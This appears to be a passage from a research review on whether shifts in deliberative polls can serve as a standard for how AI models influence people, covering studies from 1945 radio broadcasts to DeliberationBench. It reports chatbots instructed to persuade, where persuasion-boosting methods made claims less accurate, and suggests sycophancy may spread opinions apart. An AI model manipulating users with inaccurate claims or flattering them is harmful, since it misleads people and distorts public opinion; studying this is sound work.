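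People gave better reasons when they answered someone directly. About 89% of the 821 statements aimed at an individual included some justification, compared with 69% of the 1,511 statements to the group. Westwood then counted how many justified statements each participant had received from more liberal and more conservative members, and estimated how these counts related to changes in opinion on four issues. Positive numbers are moves in the liberal direction on the five-point scale:

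| Predictor | Iraq | Subsidies | Free trade | Protectionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each justified statement from a more liberal peer | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Each justified statement from a more conservative peer | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Gain in knowledge of the issue | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

All the figures in the first two rows are statistically significant except the effect of conservative peers on protectionism. One well-argued reply from a more liberal participant was associated with a move of between half a point and nearly a full point out of ten. None of the figures for knowledge is significant, so there is no clear evidence that learning more facts about the issue predicted how opinions moved.

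Westwood concludes that persuasion between individuals drives most of the opinion change, but the design cannot establish this because replies were not assigned at random. Participants who sounded undecided might have attracted more arguments and also been more likely to move, which would produce a similar table. The finding about knowledge also seems to conflict with New Haven, where the groups that learned most about revenue sharing changed their views most. Westwood's explanation is that the 2004 questions were familiar national controversies, whereas many deliberative polls cover subjects that people initially know little about. This is plausible, and it would mean that facts matter more on obscure questions.

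Goyal and colleagues examined discussion on a larger scale, in a 2021 event called Shaping Our Future. It involved 617 people in 116 online groups, organised with American colleges and universities. The participants were not a cross-section of the country, since, as Stanford News (2021) reported, about 60% were Democrats and 7% Republicans. Language models rated 6,232 statements for support of the proposal under discussion (from 0 for opposition to 2 for support), for justification and for novelty (each from 1 to 5). The researchers then related the average ratings in each group to its average shift on each proposal, on the usual 0 to 10 scale. Leaving out the smaller terms, their result is approximately:

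shift = 1.60·S + 0.47·S·J − 0.46·P

Here S is the support expressed in the discussion, J is the quality of justification and P is the group's average opinion beforehand, each measured as a difference from its overall average. If a group's statements were half a point more supportive than usual, the formula predicts a shift of 0.8 points towards the proposal. If they were also one point better justified, the predicted shift is about 1.0. Novelty made no detectable difference. The last term means that a group starting one point more favourable than average moved about half a point less towards the proposal, so the expected human shift also depends on the group's starting opinion.

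These are correlations, as Goyal and colleagues make clear. Some people may have changed their minds after reading the briefing and then voiced their new opinions in the discussion, so the support they expressed would be a result of the change, not its cause. To test this, the researchers looked only at people who had said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of each group. These silent members also moved with the opinions expressed around them, by 1.19 points for each point of support. Because the organisers assigned people to groups at random, there is little reason to expect that silent members' private reading would have moved them towards the opinions others in their group expressed. Influence through listening is therefore the more likely explanation, though the result doesn't prove it.

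It is less certain that good reasoning made the difference. The justification rating measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes" that supported the speaker's point, so a misleading story about a cousin could score higher than a careful argument from national statistics. Westwood's measure came closer to measuring the quality of reasons, but neither study checked whether the arguments were true.

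The results also weaken the idea that a poll's shift is a response to balanced argument. Every group in Shaping Our Future had balanced materials on the same proposals, but the conversations leaned in different directions, and opinions tended to move the way each group's conversation leaned. The shift for a whole poll is an average over many conversations, each with its own mixture of arguments. Even if confident speakers and group pressure don't distort that mixture (a later section considers whether they do), a model that is given an evenly divided briefing isn't receiving the same arguments as the people whose shift it is supposed to match.

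### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the America in One Room participants again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 for the most liberal answers to 10 for the most conservative. The averages reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* are:

| Issue area | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
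|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Over the weekend, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on everything else, so the overall change was only 0.27. By July, most of the large shifts had faded. Less than a third of the change on immigration remained, and about a sixth of the change on foreign policy. Nearly all of the shift on health care remained, but it had been small. The long-term effects on policy opinions appeared to vanish once the researchers compared the participants with the control group.

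Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues argue that the return to old opinions doesn't undermine the method. A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards participants forget things and go back to their usual friends and news sources. In this case they also went back to an exceptionally bitter election campaign. This defence is reasonable because returning to old opinions doesn't show that the new ones were mistaken. But the surveys don't show whether people forgot the reasons that had moved them or later heard better ones.

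A standard based on these figures therefore has to specify when opinions are measured. On immigration, the human shift was 1.17 points on the last day and about 0.3 points ten months later. The last-day figure is the closer match for a model that answers immediately after reading, but using it means treating as correct a change that most participants did not keep.

Voting showed a larger difference. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. These figures compare the groups after the event and don't subtract any difference that existed before it, so the weekend may not account for the whole gap between them. The researchers estimated that the weekend's change in policy opinions raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, and by about 6 among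 people who had started near the middle of the range. Participants were also following the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing. The weekend may have had a longer-lasting effect on their attention to politics than on their policy views.

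## How people respond to one-sided and two-sided argument

A deliberative poll can't show how far people move after hearing only one side, because all the participants hear both. The control group hears neither, or at most reads the balanced briefing. If a researcher gives a model a one-sided argument and then a balanced one, only the result for the balanced argument can be compared with a human figure from the poll.

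The missing figure has to come from other experiments on how arguments change people's opinions, which psychologists and political scientists have run since the 1940s. These experiments did not test personas or a model's own position, but their results can serve as a human comparison for tests that do. In some of the most recent experiments, a chatbot made the arguments, so those also measure how AI influences people.

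### Two broadcasts about the war with Japan

Early in 1945 the US Army worried that its soldiers were too optimistic about how soon the war would end, and ordered programmes to impress on them how much remained to be done. The producers disagreed about whether it is more persuasive to leave out the opposing arguments or to mention them when most of the evidence supports a conclusion. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested this and published the results in 1949. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints their account.

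In both versions of a radio programme, a commentator concluded that the war with Japan would last at least two years after Germany's surrender. The one-sided version ran for 15 minutes and covered Japan's stockpiles, the distances in the Pacific and the Japanese forces that American troops had yet to fight. The "both sides" version repeated all of this and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval victories and Japan's shipping losses.

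Eight platoons heard each version at their weekly orientation meeting, and another eight heard neither. The men had answered an anonymous survey a week earlier and did not know that they were in an experiment. Researchers could match both sets of answers for 625 of them. They took the share of men who raised their estimate of the war's length by at least half a year, subtracted the share who lowered it by as much, and then subtracted the same figure for the control group:

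| Group | One side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a war of less than two years | 36% | 48% |
| Had expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

About three-quarters of the men had expected a short war, so the overall effects were roughly:

one side only: 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 52 = 40%

both sides: 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 23 ≈ 42%

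Adding the opposing arguments made almost no difference to the overall effect, but it did affect which men changed their minds. The two programmes' effects differed most among men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. The one-sided programme had a net effect of 64% on them, and the two-sided programme −3%. This group was very small, though Hovland and his co-authors calculated that chance would produce such a large difference less than once in a hundred times.

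These percentages measure how many men moved but not how far, so they don't convert to a 0 to 10 scale. The "both sides" programme also spent only about four of its nineteen minutes on the other side and reached the same conclusion as the one-sided version, so it wasn't balanced in the way a briefing book is.

People also evidently notice when a supposedly complete account omits an argument they know. Neither programme in the experiment mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no stand on it. Less than a week before the broadcasts, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan. When asked what the programme had left out, 23% of the men who heard both sides named Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard one side. Among men who had expected a short war, the two-sided version beat the one-sided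 version by 16 points with those who weren't counting on much Soviet help, but by only 7 points with those who were.

### Answering an objection and merely mentioning it

Later researchers found that the persuasiveness of a two-sided message depends on whether it answers the opposing arguments (a refutational message) or only mentions them (a nonrefutational one). In Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, refutational messages on topics other than advertising were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and nonrefutational messages were less persuasive. Allen, Hale and colleagues had found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 messages (*Testing a model of message sidedness*, 1990).

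*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a persuasive message, including whether to present one side or two. It found that, on average, these choices make little difference to how persuasive a message is, which is consistent with the wartime totals of 40% and 42%.

Including opposing arguments in a case may matter more when people later hear the other side. *The Communication* (Cohen, 1964) describes a 1953 experiment by Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, in which people heard a one-sided or a two-sided case that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group heard a counter-argument. The two versions had worked equally well on people who did not hear it, but among those who did, the people who had first heard the two-sided version held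 on to their new opinion better. Psychologists call this inoculation because, like a vaccine, a small dose of the opposing case seems to prepare people for a larger one.

Cohen reports another explanation, which draws on psychologist Leon Festinger's work. A two-sided message shows listeners that a question is controversial, so they may have discussed it with friends during the week. Their opinions might then have lasted because their friends shared them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but the New Haven poll gives some reason to take the second seriously, since discussing revenue sharing changed opinions there and the briefing alone did not.

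### When two sides really compete

All the messages discussed so far argue for a conclusion, including those their designers called two-sided. A briefing book leaves readers to draw their own conclusion, which may itself reduce how far they shift. Cohen describes a 1952 experiment on devaluing the dollar in which more than twice as many listeners moved in the intended direction when the speaker stated the conclusion as when the speaker left them to draw it. Later studies generally failed to confirm this result.

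Experiments on competing frames come closer to a balanced briefing. A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. Limits on urban growth, for example, can be presented in terms of their effect on open space or on the local economy. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), gave adults and students different mixtures of frames about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They had first asked other people which frames were strong and which were weak. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out, while a strong frame tended to prevail over a weak one. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it.

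This is the most useful of the older results for designing a test of models, because it separates the number of arguments from their strength. A model that does not change its position when one case is clearly stronger responds differently from people.

The order of the two sides can also matter. Cohen reviews a 1925 study in which the side presented first had the advantage, and a later one by Hovland and Wallace Mandell in which most groups moved toward the side presented last. In another experiment, people wrote down their opinion after hearing one side and before hearing the other. Those who wrote for publication then moved less toward the second side, while writing anonymously had no such effect. Estimates of how far people or models move after hearing balanced argument should therefore average over both orders, and researchers should keep any answers they collect between the two sides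 private.

### How far one-sided argument moves people

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019), a draft book that reanalyses and repeats many persuasion experiments, estimates that an opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically shifts opinion by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. For a rough comparison, that is 0.3 points on a 0 to 10 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 3. Between a third and a half of the average effect remains ten days later.

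In one of Coppock's experiments, people who read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a 14.5% flat tax ended up between half a point and one point more favourable to the tax, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who had read nothing. Democrats and Republicans started far apart but moved by similar amounts, both in a sample of about 1,000 online workers and among policy professionals in Washington. Coppock argues that people with very different opinions normally respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by about the same distance.

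Coppock's finding seems to conflict with the wartime experiment, where initial opinion made a large difference. This is partly because the Army study counted men whose answers changed by at least half a year, while Coppock compares average answers. The Army's subgroups were also small. Coppock's evidence is the better guide to what a one-sided political message usually does, and if he is right, researchers can use much the same human benchmark for a persona of either party.

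*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of one-sided argument in conversation, where the persuader can reply. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to win them over to a particular position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

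Some participants instead read a 200-word message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had written. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than its message, or 41% more, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points out of 100. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.5 also imply about 7. On a 0 to 10 scale, these results and Coppock's are approximately:

| One-sided material | Average shift, out of 10 |
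|---|---|
| Article arguing for a flat tax | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | 0.7 |
| Conversation with Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model | 0.6 |
| The same model, choosing its most persuasive replies | 0.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | 1.1 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1.2 |

For the fourth row, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that one. With this method, a small chatbot that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Using personal information about the user helped much less, adding under half a point out of 100 on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the shift, or about 0.4 points out of ten.

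All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) goes beyond comparisons with written messages by testing AI against skilled human persuaders, and finds that AI is more persuasive in text-based dialogue.

These shifts are surprisingly large. A nine-minute argument for one side evidently can move people about as far as a long weekend spent on both sides did in Dallas, where the two parties' averages moved by roughly 0.7 and 1.1 points on a typical divisive proposal. The comparison is loose, because the Dallas figures ignore direction and the British participants discussed different issues.

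A chatbot seems to move people less when it is not instructed to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts in their experiment as modest compared with those that Hackenburg and colleagues found. They report that individual participants' answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of ten on questions from America in One Room, and by 1.30 on questions about AI chatbots. These averages measure gross change, so they are not directly comparable to the similarly sized figures in the table, which are net shifts relative to people who did not receive the argument.

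### A ratio between one-sided and balanced shifts

The experiments suggest a way to compare people and models without requiring them to move the same distance. Researchers could divide the shift after balanced argument by the shift after one-sided argument:

balance ratio = balanced shift ÷ one-sided shift

Suppose people move 0.9 points after reading the case for a proposal and 0.3 after reading the cases for and against it, while a model moves 3.0 and 1.0. The model moves more than three times as far as people under either condition, but the balance ratio is one-third for both people and the model because the opposing case reduces their shifts by the same proportion. The model is therefore easier to move in general, but not unusually vulnerable to one-sided argument. If it had moved 3.0 points under both conditions, the opposing case would have had no effect.

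It would be convenient to have one typical human value for this ratio, but the evidence doesn't support one. The Army totals give 42 ÷ 40, or about 1, for a programme that mentioned the other side and still argued against it. Chong and Druckman's results imply a value near 0 when two strong cases meet, and a higher one when the opposing case is weak. Simple arithmetic shows why. If the case for a proposal alone moves people up by a, the case against alone moves them down by b, and the effects add, then:

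balance ratio = (a − b) ÷ a = 1 − b/a

With a = 0.8, the ratio is 0 if b is also 0.8, and 0.75 if b is 0.2. It is negative if the case against is stronger. Real effects may not simply add, especially when one text is a reply to the other. The ratio is also useless when the one-sided shift is close to zero.

The ratio therefore has to come from people who answer the same questions after reading the same texts as the model. This requires four randomly assigned groups, who read the case for, the case against, both or neither. A researcher could build the texts from a deliberative poll's briefing materials, but can't use the poll's own shift as the balanced figure, because it also includes the effects of discussion and expert panels. Dividing that shift by the effect of a short one-sided article would give a ratio that reflects the weekend of deliberation as well as the addition of a second side.

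### Why a typical shift is not a correct one

These experiments measure how far people move, but the 40% and 42% figures don't show whether too many soldiers changed their minds or too few. Japan surrendered about three months after Germany did, so the soldiers whom the commentator persuaded in the 1945 broadcasts had moved away from the right answer. The later experiment had the same problem, because the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. It may still have been reasonable to believe the speakers. Most military experts in early 1945 thought that the evidence pointed to a long war, and few people knew about the American atomic bomb.

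People also respond to the source of an argument. Schramm reprints a 1951 experiment in which Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles on topics such as atomic submarines but attributed them to different sources. With a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the net share of cases in which students moved toward the article's position was 23.0%. With an untrustworthy source, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda, it was 6.6%. It makes sense to trust Oppenheimer more on submarines. Four weeks later, however, the figures were about 12% and 14%, so trustworthy sources no longer had an advantage. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people still remember what they read after they stop connecting it with its source. If so, the later figure for untrustworthy sources reflects forgetting, and a model that still has access to the source's name has no reason to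 match it.

In the AI conversations, the arguments that moved people most were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible, and conversations with more checkable claims tended to move people further. But the training methods and instructions that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. GPT-4o made roughly 25 claims per conversation when told to rely on facts and evidence, and participants could hardly have examined each one in nine minutes without fact checkers.

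## Whether opinion after deliberation deserves to be a standard

Someone who hears a one-sided broadcast or talks to a persuasive chatbot can change their mind for bad reasons, so the amount that one-sided argument usually moves people doesn't show how much it should move them. But defenders of deliberative polling hold that the opinion changes in their polls deserve respect because of how people arrive at them. Anyone who uses those changes as a standard for AI relies on that claim.

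### The argument for the standard

In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion, and they set five conditions for it. Participants should support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, answer each other's arguments with contrary ones, talk and listen with civility and respect, and judge arguments on their merits, regardless of who makes them or how. Every view held by a significant part of the population should also receive attention. Fishkin and Luskin call these conditions "strictly procedural" because they don't require anyone to reason in a particular style or accept any particular premise.

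The case for using the results as a standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A deliberative poll gives people balanced, accurate information and a hearing for every side.
2. People who change their answers under these conditions do so mainly because they recognise reasons that they accept.
3. A change that comes about in this way is legitimate, whichever direction it takes.
4. The shifts in deliberative polls are therefore a legitimate standard for how opinion should change.

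Hewitt and colleagues make essentially this argument when they use deliberative polls to judge how AI influences people, but they treat its conclusion as a default that further evidence could overturn.

Fishkin and Luskin make a weaker claim, that the results have "some recommending force" for policymakers and, conditionally, for the public. They compare a poll with the "original position" of the philosopher John Rawls, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Philosophers have to imagine what such people would choose, whereas the organisers of a poll can bring citizens together and ask them. They still expect people who did not attend to consider the merits of a policy for themselves. For those people, the result is a better cue than an ordinary poll provides, but it has less authority than a standard because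 they can weigh it and reject it.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, explain what it would mean for deliberation to improve someone's opinion. They imagine the answer a person would give with unlimited information and reflection, and define it as the one that best fits that person's own values and interests. On a scale from 0 to 1, an actual answer is more appropriate the closer it is to this ideal:

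appropriateness = 1 − |actual answer − ideal answer|

Suppose someone's answer is 0.7 and their ideal answer would be 0.4. The appropriateness of their answer is one minus the distance between the two, which is also 0.7. Appropriateness rises to 0.9 if deliberation moves their answer to 0.5, and falls to 0.5 if deliberation moves their answer to 0.9. Nobody can observe the ideal answer, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, so a poll shows that people have moved but not whether they have moved closer to the ideal. The case for the standard therefore depends heavily on why they moved.

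### Whether people respond to reasons

Fishkin and Luskin's main evidence is that learning and opinion change go together. Participants who knew the most at the end of a poll accounted for a disproportionate share of the net shift. Average gains of around 10 percentage points on factual questions were common, and some were much larger. In a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew how the prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%. Participants' education, sex and other social characteristics barely predicted how their opinions changed. After deliberation, their policy views also matched their values and factual beliefs more closely.

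A Danish poll before the 2000 referendum on the euro best illustrates what balance can add. Researchers asked participants about some facts that suited the Yes campaign and others that suited the No campaign. Before the deliberative weekend, while participants were talking to family, friends and colleagues, supporters of each side mainly learned the facts that suited their own side. During the weekend, they learned more of the facts that suited the other side.

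None of this proves that the facts changed people's minds. A participant who listens closely will probably learn more, but will also take in more of everything else, including slogans and other speakers' confidence. Knowledge and opinion change could then rise together even if the knowledge had little effect on opinion. Westwood found no clear link between the two on familiar national issues, and Goyal and colleagues found that silent participants moved with the opinions around them. *Change for the Better* compared opinion change in deliberation with democratic theorists' claims about what should happen, and found "substantial, though qualified, support" for several of those claims.

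In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explicitly ask readers to grant "one reasonable assumption", that the changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. The assumption is reasonable, but two well-known objections to deliberation challenge it.

### Group polarization

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. This is probably because a group that leans one way will produce more arguments for that side, and because its members may adjust their opinions to fit in.

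In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met separately. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. If deliberative polls worked this way, the shift in opinion would depend on who was in the room, and it would be hard to see why anyone else should respect it.

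Fishkin and Luskin reply that deliberative polls differ from such discussions in important ways. Random assignment mixes people with different views, and moderators make sure each group hears the main arguments on both sides. The group doesn't have to reach a verdict, and its members give their final answers in a confidential questionnaire.

Confidentiality is probably the weakest of these protections. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that after like-minded people deliberated, even their anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike. If people move with their group when nobody can see their answers, a deliberative poll has to rely mainly on mixed membership and balanced argument.

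Whether these are enough is a question about results, and Luskin and colleagues examined a great many of them. They analysed 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group's opinions on each issue separately gave them 2,601 cases. For each case they calculated three quantities:

homogenization = spread of opinion before − spread after

polarization = change in the group's average, counted as positive if it moves towards the nearer end of the scale

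domination = change in the group's average, counted as positive if it moves towards the starting average of the group's more advantaged members

The spread is the standard deviation, which is larger when people's answers lie further from the average. Luskin and colleagues measured advantage by sex, education and income, and by all three combined. If conformity and status were driving opinion, the three quantities should be well above zero. The averages, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, were:

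| Quantity | Average, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.13 |
| Polarization | −0.22 |
| Domination by men | 0.08 |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.13 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | about 0 |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.15 |

Groups became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but only slightly. They moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases and away from it a little more often. The average change was small. If five people in a group of 20 with a mean answer of 6 came down by one point, the mean would fall by 0.25, which is more than the average change in the table. Some of the moderation may be noise, since randomness in people's answers is enough to pull extreme scores towards the middle.

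In these polls, the average net shift in opinion was about 0.9 points out of ten, ignoring direction, and the average gross change was about 2.0. Groups moved back towards the middle about as often as they moved outwards. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, also found persuasion and not polarization in a large randomised experiment on deliberation.

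The Colorado results don't really conflict with the polling results, since Schkade and colleagues studied like-minded people and deliberative polls mix people with different views. Polarization is therefore a good reason not to treat just any group discussion as a standard, but it is a poor objection to using a well-run deliberative poll.

### Domination by some speakers

Critics also worry that educated, articulate white men will dominate the discussion and pull everyone else towards their opinions. In 2005 Fishkin and Luskin could answer only with impressions. Overwhelming majorities of participants had said that no small group dominated the discussion, and the organisers agreed.

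Luskin and colleagues later tested whether deliberating groups move towards the views of their advantaged members. Depending on the measure of advantage, groups did so in between 44.7% and 48.5% of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. Men and women moved towards each other's positions, as did people with more and less education and people with higher and lower incomes. In each pair, the advantaged side moved slightly further.

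This is good evidence that social status doesn't routinely decide the outcome, but weaker evidence about confident individuals. A forceful speaker with little education and a low income could sway a whole group, and this would not show up as domination in these figures. Such speakers would also push opinion in different directions in different groups, so their influence would largely cancel out in an average over 2,601 cases. A persuasive speaker could still sway a group within the speaking-time limits set by the software that Goyal and colleagues describe.

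Luskin and colleagues infer from the near-zero averages that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments. They describe this as a rough diagnostic, since it counts against three specific distortions but doesn't rule out others. Suppose a briefing booklet made the case for a proposal look better than it was. Every group might then move towards the proposal. Groups that started in favour would add to the polarization figure and groups that started against would subtract from it, so the average could stay near zero even though the booklet had misled everyone. Vetting the booklet reduces that danger, but experts still have to decide what goes into it.

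### Roots in Western liberal democracy

Hewitt and colleagues concede that deliberative polling grew out of Western liberal democracy and may rest on ideas about desirable influence that other traditions, such as communitarian and Confucian thought, don't share. Their data come only from the United States.

A defender can point out that organisers have run deliberative polls in many kinds of countries. The 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed include one in China and one in Bulgaria, and the results outside the English-speaking democracies were much the same. The five conditions are also fairly undemanding. Fishkin and Luskin contrast them with stricter theories, which require participants to reason from philosophical principles that everyone could be expected to accept.

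This reply shows that people in many countries can deliberate in this way, but the critics doubt that everyone has reason to treat the outcome as authoritative. For example, one condition is that people should ignore who is making an argument. In a community that gives special weight to elders or religious scholars, members may think that ignoring a speaker's standing means throwing away useful information. They could take part in a deliberative poll, follow its rules and still see no reason to prefer its result to the elders' advice.

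The condition that significant views deserve attention raises a more practical difficulty, because which views are significant depends on the population. Arguments that belong in a balanced booklet on gun ownership in Texas might not belong in one for Japan. Properly run polls in the two places could then produce different shifts on the same proposal, each legitimate for the people concerned. This isn't a problem for a government that wants to know what its own citizens think, but a company whose chatbot talks to people in both places would have to choose whose shift to use.

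### A fair process can reach a wrong answer

Some fair procedures make whatever result they produce the right one. If two people agree to toss a coin to decide who goes first, nothing besides the toss determines who should. In a criminal trial, by contrast, a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, because whether the defendant committed the crime does not depend on the verdict.

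Deliberative polls cover questions of both value and fact, often in the same proposal. A fair discussion among a town's residents may be the best way to decide how much risk to accept from a nuclear plant, but it can't establish how often reactors fail. If the experts are honestly mistaken about the failure rate, participants will respond sensibly to what they hear and move in the wrong direction, much as the soldiers did in 1945 when they accepted a reasonable forecast of a long war.

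Defenders of deliberative polls can also reply that participants, though not infallible, are more likely to be right than people who haven't heard both sides and questioned competing experts. That seems true for most issues, but it is a reason to value the poll as a guide to the truth, and there are other guides. On a purely factual question, a good review of the research may be a better guide than 500 well-briefed citizens. The alternative of basing standards directly on the evidence is covered in a later section.

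Legitimacy matters most when people who disagree have to live with the same decision. The losing side in a vote on nuclear power can accept the result because the process was fair, even if they still think the result is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot whether nuclear power is safe isn't taking part in a collective decision, and mainly wants a correct and useful answer. But a chatbot that shifts millions of people's opinions in the same direction can affect a collective decision, so the legitimacy of its influence is a reasonable concern. The argument from fair process therefore applies better to the study of AI's influence on people than to the study of a model's own position.

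### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues turned the argument into a test in *DeliberationBench*, which they released in March 2026 and published in conference proceedings that July. The test measures how AI models influence people, not the positions the models themselves take.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four polls: three in the America in One Room series and a forum on chatbots that Stanford held with Meta. In total, 2,460 Americans took part. More than half of the proposals concern how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should be as human-like as possible. The rest cover taxes, benefits, emissions, energy and voting. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the poll.

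They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10, talked to the model and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed their assigned topic. The others formed a control group and chatted about travel, so the researchers could check whether simply using a chatbot, or answering the questions twice, produced the same changes.

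The researchers gave the models no instructions for the topic conversations except not to reveal their name or maker. Participants received an editable opening message that asked the chatbot to act as a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. On average, the conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

About 44% of the people who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Among everyone who discussed a topic, the gross change was 0.94 points on the America in One Room questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. The comparable figure in the 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues studied was about 2.0, so ten minutes with a chatbot was followed by roughly half as much individual movement as a full deliberative poll. But the questions were different, and all these figures include some random variation in people's answers.

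In their main test, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both on the America in One Room questions (p = 0.02) and on the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that an association at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time if there were none. The association also held among people of the same party and among people who started with similar opinions.

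The researchers found no evidence of an association in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26) and conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. They are probably right, but the control group was only about a third the size of the discussion group, so a weak association would have been harder to detect there.

An association across proposals tells us less about distance than it may seem to. Suppose a poll and two chatbots produced these average shifts on three proposals:

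| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Both chatbots have a correlation of 1 with the poll, because their shifts rise and fall with the poll's. But Chatbot X moves people only a fifth as far as deliberation did, and Chatbot Y moves them towards proposal C when deliberation moved them away from it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correlation whether a chatbot moves people by the right amount, or even in the right direction on every proposal. They would have to compare the shifts on each proposal.

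The six models had very similar effects on people's views, with no significant overall difference between them, although participants rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most measures of how accurate, compelling or enjoyable the models were. All six models date from 2025, and later ones may have different effects.

### Opinions spread out instead of drawing together

In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 points on average, but after the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room questions and by 0.10 on the questions about chatbots.

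The results also differed for the gap between the parties. In the polls, the average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After the AI conversations, it grew by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71).

The rise in spread from before to after was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but its difference from the change in the control group was not (p = 0.07). It is therefore uncertain whether discussing politics with a chatbot widened the spread. There is stronger evidence that the conversations did not bring people's views closer together the way the polls had.

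Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot that agrees with its user challenges them less than an opponent in person would, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that each participant talked to the chatbot alone and could steer the conversation. Someone worried about the cost of a benefit might ask only about cost, and someone worried about poverty only about poverty. Both could get accurate answers and still end up further apart.

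Either explanation would weaken the claim that the conversations have the virtues of deliberation. Fishkin and Luskin's conditions require contrary arguments, and nobody in a private chat is responsible for supplying them. The average shifts can still resemble those in a deliberative poll, because individual shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

### A warning against using the benchmark as a target

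Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the benchmark, which at first seems to contradict their main idea. Kroner Dale and colleagues write that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same topic. This would seem to make a perfect match the ideal, but they explicitly deny that a correlation of one is the best result. They treat a correlation near or below zero as a reason for concern.

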